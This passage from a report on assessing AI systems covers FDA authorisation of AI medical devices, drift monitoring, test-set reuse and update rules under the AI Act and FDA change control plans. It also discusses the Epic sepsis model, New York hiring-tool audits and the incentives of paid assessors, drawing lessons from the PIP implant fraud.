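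### Medical devices in the United States

The United States has long required assessment of medical devices that use AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews these devices, and by July 2025 its public list of them had more than 1,200 entries. In Europe, the maker chooses a notified body to assess the device, whereas in the United States the FDA usually makes the decision itself.

Most of these devices reached the market through a procedure called 510(k). The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, meaning that it has the same purpose and is at least as safe and effective. Comparing it with an older device removes the need for an absolute pass mark. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo procedure, which also creates a category for later devices. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires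 the most evidence.

In 2018 the FDA used its De Novo procedure to authorise IDx-DR, which looks for eye disease in people with diabetes. It was the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening decision without a doctor interpreting the images. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it at ten primary care sites, where they enrolled 900 patients and could analyse the results of 819. Experts at a separate reading centre determined the correct diagnoses from more detailed images.

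| | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients detected | More than 85% | 173 of 198 (87.4%) |
| Healthy patients cleared | More than 82.5% | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |

Here, "sick" means having more than a mild form of the disease. The trial had most of what the AI Act leaves open: a defined group of patients, a test oracle and numerical targets set beforehand. It is strong evidence that IDx-DR detects more than 80% of sick patients, but weaker evidence that it detects more than 85%. A system that detects exactly 85% would do at least this well in about 20% of such trials, so IDx-DR would fail a binomial test at the 5% level against the 85% target.

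The FDA's rules for the new category require later makers to measure how many sick and healthy patients their systems classify correctly, and how much the results vary with the user and the camera, but they set no minimum values. A reviewer can compare a new system with IDx-DR. However, if each device may be two percentage points worse than the one before, the detection rate could fall from 90% to 80% in five generations. Reviewers can refuse such a device, but they would have to compare it with devices older than its immediate predecessor.

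In Europe, notified bodies already assess most AI that supports diagnosis under medical device law. The AI Act's requirements will become part of that assessment in August 2028. The Commission may limit some of these requirements where the medical rules protect patients equally well, and must specify such cases by 2 August 2027.

### The auditors of six AI companies

Companies can also agree with a government to accept outside assessment. On 29 September 2026, several AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

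The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the common criteria are due. Until the minimum standards exist, an auditor could use a company's own safety policy or an existing standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. An audit against the company's own policy would show whether the company keeps its promises but not whether those promises are strict enough, and the six results would be hard to compare.

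Hiring auditors early gives them time to learn how a company works and to arrange access to its models and records, and their experience could improve the standards. But the companies are choosing auditors before anyone knows what expertise the audits will require. Checking who approved a model's release takes different skills from testing whether users can get the model to help with a cyberattack.

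Minimum standards for internal controls would probably resemble a management standard more than a test method. They might require a company to test each new model for dangerous abilities and have a senior manager approve the results. An auditor could confirm that the company had done both. To judge whether the model was safe enough to release, the auditor would also need a test method and a limit on what the model may do.

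## Updates, drift and the track record of certificates

Suppose an assessor certifies version 7 of a scratch detector in March, after a test shows that it misses fewer than 2% of scratched parts. By December, the factory may be painting its parts a new colour, or the supplier may have installed version 12. The March test is still good evidence about version 7 under March conditions, but its relevance to December depends on what has changed.

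### Two kinds of drift

Drift is engineers' term for changes in the conditions in which a system works. In the risk formula, drift is a change in p(x), the mix of inputs, or in p(y | x), the relation between inputs and right answers.

If the factory starts painting parts green, the camera takes photographs unlike those in the test, but the right verdict for any given photograph stays the same. Researchers call this change in the inputs covariate shift. If the factory instead tightens its limit for scratches from five millimetres to two, the photographs look the same as before, but a part with a three-millimetre scratch is now faulty. This change in the right answers is known as concept drift.

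The American company Epic, whose patient-record software many hospitals use, supplies a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. COVID-19 changed the mix of hospital patients in spring 2020, and fever became a weaker sign of the bacterial infections that often cause sepsis. Andrew Wong and colleagues counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals and found that the daily total rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April. The count doesn't show how many alerts were false, since the remaining patients may have been sicker.

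### What monitoring can detect

Monitoring inputs takes little effort because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. Schweighofer and colleagues warn against comparing only averages and variances, because very different datasets can share them. They recommend statistical tests that compare whole distributions.

For example, a factory could measure the brightness of 500 photographs from the certification test and 500 from last week. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two samples in the share of photographs below any one level of brightness. With samples of this size, chance alone produces a gap above 8.6 percentage points less than 5% of the time. If 30% of the old photographs and 45% of the new ones are darker than some level, the gap is at least 15 points, so the lighting has probably changed.

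A photograph has too many pixels to test each one. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore use a neural network to reduce it to a shorter list of numbers, then test each one at a stricter significance level to allow for the number of tests. With 50 numbers, the gap would have to exceed about 12 points. If the factory repeats a test every week at the 5% level, it must also expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes.

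An alarm can go off even when the detector has not become worse. For example, a rise in the share of red parts is harmless if the detector meets its requirements on every colour. Schweighofer and colleagues advise checking performance on a fresh, labelled sample after each alarm to see whether the change is harmful.

Input monitoring cannot detect the tighter scratch limit, because the photographs are the same. Someone has to keep determining the right answers to detect concept drift, for instance by inspecting randomly chosen parts. This is slow when faults are rare. If 1% of parts have scratches, an inspector who examines 200 parts a day will find about two scratched ones daily and need about 75 days to find the 149 required for the shortest test of a 2% miss rate. A bank may wait years to learn whether its borrowers repay. Meanwhile, it can watch the share of applicants that the model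 flags, but a change in that share could have several causes.

Bisconti and Galisai want standards to specify what providers should monitor continuously, what they should test at intervals and which changes call for a formal reassessment. The provider would write down the decision rule in advance. Otherwise, the people who have to pay for a new test will decide whether a drop in performance is serious enough to require one.

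### Why an old test set wears out

The usual response to drift is to retrain the model on new data. This can make the model worse at tasks it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a detector retrained mainly on green parts may start to miss scratches on red ones. The new version also needs its own test.

Old test photographs become less informative each time they are reused to test a new version. Suppose version 8 misses 12 of 400 scratched parts, or 3%, and fails. The developers add those 12 photographs to the training data, and version 9 detects all 400 scratched parts and passes. It may still miss about 3% of new scratched parts, because the developers corrected it using photographs from the test itself.

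Keeping the photographs secret slows this process but doesn't stop it. Even if the developers learn only whether each version passed, they can keep trying variants until one happens to suit those 400 parts.

Some evidence suggests that reuse does less harm than this example implies. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but the models that had done best on the old set generally did best on the new one too. The researchers attributed the drop mainly to the new photographs being slightly harder, not to overuse of the old ones. But ImageNet's test set has tens of thousands of images, and developers can much more easily fit a model to 400 parts by accident.

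Using new photographs for every test solves the problem of reuse, but if a supplier keeps submitting inadequate versions, one will still eventually pass by luck.

Schweighofer and colleagues propose two procedures that keep the risk of any false pass in the whole series at 5%. In one, fixed-sequence testing, the assessor tests the versions in order, each at the full 5% level, and stops permanently at the first failure. A single unlucky result can therefore end the series for a good product.

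The fallback procedure divides the 5% among the planned versions in advance. With ten versions and equal shares, each one receives 0.5%. If a version passes, the next one can use its level as well:

| Version | Significance level if all earlier versions passed | Scratched parts needed, without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 263 |
| 2 | 1% | 228 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 208 |
| 4 | 2% | 194 |
| 10 | 5% | 149 |

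If version 4 fails, version 5 has to pass at 0.5% again, with 263 parts. A supplier with a good record therefore needs fewer test parts, while a failure means more parts for the next version but doesn't end the series. The supplier has to decide at the start how many versions to plan for. Both procedures still need test data that the developers haven't used. Schweighofer and colleagues describe this work as ongoing research and leave open how to preserve a certificate when a customer adapts the model to its own factory.

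### Rules for changing an approved system

The AI Act and the FDA's rules for medical devices both try to separate updates that need a new assessment from those that don't.

Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. The term, as defined in Osborne Clarke's edition of the Act, covers a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. It must also affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count. A customer who makes a substantial modification becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

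Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, tries the definition on a retailer's system for ranking job applicants. The think tank CERRE published the paper in a series supported by companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in light rules for updates. If the retailer starts using the system to judge its own employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. Other cases are less clear:

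- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the model every year on new applications, which slightly changes the error rates for different groups.
- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist in the settings menu, without touching the code or the training data.

Whether a change requires a new assessment depends largely on what the first one covered, so a provider can reduce its later work by describing many possible changes at the start. For recruitment systems, the provider carries out the first assessment itself, so no outsider decides whether the description is too broad. Schnurr asks the Commission's AI Office for criteria and lists of examples, and points to existing guidance on software changes in medical devices as a model. When a new assessment is needed, general EU guidance on product rules lets makers keep test results for aspects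 that the modification doesn't affect.

The definition also applies to only one system at a time. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate the risk of an operation and a second, which relies on this estimate, to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The maker of the risk program recalibrates it on newer patients, as planned, and its accuracy improves. But the scores now mean something different, so the alarm program may miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has modified it.

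Drift without an update is not a modification, since nobody has changed the system, so other rules have to deal with it, and these work only if someone notices the drift. The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them. If they have reason to think that a system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A notified body that finds that a system no longer complies must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time.

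The FDA handles updates through predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer may submit a plan with its device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without seeking authorisation again. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) contains the current advice.

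Healthcare Dive describes one of the agency's examples, a program that watches intensive-care patients and raises an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Its plan would have three parts:

1. The description of modifications states what will change, here the rate of false alarms, while the program must detect at least as many unstable patients as before.
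2. The modification protocol specifies how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed acceptance criteria and deliver the update.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

If the retrained model meets the criteria, the manufacturer installs it, records the change and updates the information for users. If it doesn't meet them, the plan doesn't cover the update, and the manufacturer will probably need a new authorisation. The FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify.

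The guidance also sets conditions for test data. According to Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a consultancy's transcription of the previous version, these data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. To show that its device is equivalent to one with a plan, a maker must compare it with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not a later update. This prevents unreviewed updates from becoming the standard of comparison.

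| | AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that need a new assessment | Unplanned ones that affect compliance or alter the purpose | Those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless a plan covers them |
| Who accepts the plan | A notified body if the system needs one, otherwise the provider | The FDA |
| Detail required | Changes documented in advance, with no fixed format for limits | Specific changes, methods and acceptance criteria |
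| Drift without an update | Monitoring duties and possible loss of the certificate | Outside the plan, though makers must report serious injuries |

The American plan is stricter on the most important point, because the FDA rather than the manufacturer decides in advance which changes are acceptable. It is also a good way to reduce the cost of frequent updates. But the FDA reviews the plan and not each result, so it relies on the manufacturer to run the later tests honestly and to avoid reusing the test data so often that the results become unreliable.

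### When a supplier replaces the language model

Both sets of rules are harder to apply when the update comes from another company. Suppose a firm sells a service that reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and flags urgent cases. The service sends each description to a language model on another company's servers. That company retires the model and offers a newer one.

In the firm's original test, the service missed 3% of urgent cases, and it was required to miss at most 4% in every group of patients. With the new model, it misses 2% overall but 6% among patients who write in a second language, so it no longer meets the requirement.

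The AI Act's requirements for such medical devices start in August 2028. Under them, this replacement would be a substantial modification if the firm hadn't planned for it. Schnurr finds that the answer for a similar replacement in the recruitment system depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it. A bare statement that "the language model may change" should not be enough, since it sets no limits on the effects. A useful plan would require a test on new cases from every group before the switch and specify which results would prevent it.

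The firm remains responsible even though it didn't choose the change. The Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier of a component promises the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. A sensible contract would also require the supplier to give several months' notice and keep the old model available while the firm tests the new one. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, the firm may have to choose between closing its service and running an untested version.

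In the United States, the modification protocol in a change control plan has to cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The firm can describe its own tests and updates, but only the supplier knows how it collected the data and trained the new model. The FDA might accept thorough testing instead, but its recommended examples mostly involve manufacturers retraining their own models. Without an authorised plan, the firm would probably need a new authorisation.

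The agency is still working on this. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on subjects including monitoring after sale. One proposal, as Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) explains, would let developers of language models voluntarily give the agency confidential information about them. Drug regulation has a similar arrangement for the makers of capsules, who may not want to reveal their ingredients to the drug company. This would help reviewers judge a new model, but it wouldn't oblige a supplier to keep the old one running. Patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments, reports Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

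### The Epic sepsis model

There is little evidence on how assessed AI systems perform in use. The best-known case is Epic's sepsis model, which no regulator had approved. It reached hundreds of American hospitals without FDA review, based on tests by the company and its customers.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an independent evaluation of the model, using the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. The researchers counted an alert whenever the model's score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

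| | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis that the model flagged | 843 of 2,552 (33%) |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 of 38,455 (18%) |
| Alerted stays in which the patient had sepsis | 843 of 6,971 (12%) |

The researchers also calculated how often the model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Guessing would get 50%, and a perfect model would get 100%. Epic reported 76% to 83% in its documents, but they found 63%.

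Epic objected that hospitals should adjust the model before they use it. The study covered only one hospital system and defined sepsis differently from Epic. It measured predictions and not treatment, so it couldn't show whether the alerts helped or harmed patients. A later study of nine hospitals in another network found that the model's performance varied considerably and tended to be worse where sepsis was more common.

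Epic revised the model in 2022 and began to recommend training it on each hospital's own data. In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues found a likely reason for the original version's good results in earlier tests. On data from 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, the model scored 62% when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It scored close to 50% when they also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors were already acting, such as orders for tests. This is a form of data leakage, which an assessor with a good test method could have found before the model went on sale.

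### Recalls and missing clinical studies

Researchers studying AI devices authorised by the FDA have mostly had to work from public records. In 2024, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues checked whether 521 devices authorised between 1995 and 2022 had published clinical validation, meaning tests on data from real patients. They found none for 226 devices (43%). Only 22 had undergone a randomised trial.

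The study shows that a hospital often can't check the evidence behind an authorisation before it buys a device. These 226 devices may still work well, and manufacturers may have tested them and given the results to the FDA without publishing them.

Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI medical devices authorised up to November 2024 and found 182 recalls, which involved 60 devices, or about 6%. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they mostly affected devices without reported clinical validation.

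That timing suggests more testing before sale might have caught some of the faults. But recalls are a poor measure of how often AI fails. A manufacturer recalls a device only after someone notices a fault and reports it, and a gradual rise in missed diagnoses is much harder to notice than a program that crashes. The figures also include faults in parts of the device other than the AI. Devices with and without validation differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that missing validation caused the recalls. The low overall share could mean that most devices work well or that few hospitals check.

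### Audits of hiring tools in New York

New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. If an employer uses an automated tool to substantially assist or replace its own judgement, it must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before use. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies if it publishes the figure, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

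In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of such tools.

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. It applies only to tools that carry enough weight in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Some employers might use no such tool, and the students may have missed some reports. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an employer that breaks the law from one that the law doesn't cover. Jacob Metcalf, one of the researchers, said auditors had told them of clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it because the numbers were bad. If that is common, the published ratios make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

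The state's comptroller examined enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years, which isn't surprising because applicants seldom know that software rejected them. The 32 companies are too few to estimate compliance across the city, but the gap between the two counts shows that the results depend heavily on the reviewer.

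### Assessors paid by those they assess

A maker usually chooses and pays its own assessor. An assessor that fails many products may lose customers to a more lenient one, and the people harmed by a bad product have no say in the choice. Assessors of AI systems can be lenient without lying, because they make many debatable decisions, such as whether a test set is representative or a provider's tests are adequate, and can resolve each doubt in the customer's favour.

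The best evidence on the track record of certificates comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories there. Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, but the share was 59% according to independent measurements. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

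The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The auditors' fees had also been so low that some could hardly have paid for a proper measurement. An AI assessor with a valuable reputation may behave better. Still, the results show that how assessors are chosen and paid can greatly change what they report, even when the measurement is straightforward.

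### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE marking. TÜV Rheinland, a German company separate from TÜV AUSTRIA, was its notified body and had approved PIP's quality system and examined the design documents. The documents specified medical silicone, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. By then, an estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

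TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. According to the European Court of Justice, it announced every visit and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. Purchase records might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. The court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine such records, unless they had evidence that a device might not comply.

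An approved quality system therefore did not guarantee that the product matched its documents. An AI company could similarly deceive an auditor by presenting the records of a carefully tested model while running a cheaper one on its servers. PIP committed deliberate fraud, so the case is weak evidence of how often honest companies with certified systems sell bad products. But it shows that an assessor can miss such fraud if it examines only what the maker chooses to present.

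### Accreditation, liability and surveillance

Defenders of private certification reply that assessors have strong reasons to be careful. Accreditation bodies and authorities check their competence and can end their right to issue certificates, and victims can sue them. Assessors also have to return for surveillance audits, so a maker can't prepare for one inspection and relax afterward.

The AI Act contains versions of all three safeguards. Notified bodies are monitored by authorities and must carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. They must periodically audit the provider's quality system, and may retest the AI system during these audits. They must also tell other notified bodies which certificates they have refused or withdrawn, so a provider that fails with one can't hide it from the next. These safeguards don't apply to the many high-risk systems that providers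 assess themselves.

But similar safeguards existed in the PIP case. A German authority had designated TÜV Rheinland, whose auditors returned regularly. Liability came slowly and unevenly. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one patient's claim in 2017, while a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, more than ten years after the discovery. Liability may be even harder to establish for AI. A rejected job applicant would have to learn that a model caused the rejection, prove that the model was faulty and show that a careful assessor would have noticed.

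The EU later strengthened its safeguards for medical devices. Since 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states have joined national authorities in examining notified bodies. The current medical device law also requires unannounced visits at least once every five years, and sample tests of products. These measures address the weakness because they let assessors see things the maker hasn't prepared.

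Such checks can be cheaper for AI than for implants. A tester can often use an online service through an ordinary customer account, without telling the provider, and compare the results with those in the certificate. If an accreditation body retested a randomly chosen 5% of certified systems, an assessor that issued 40 certificates a year would have an 87% chance of having at least one retested.
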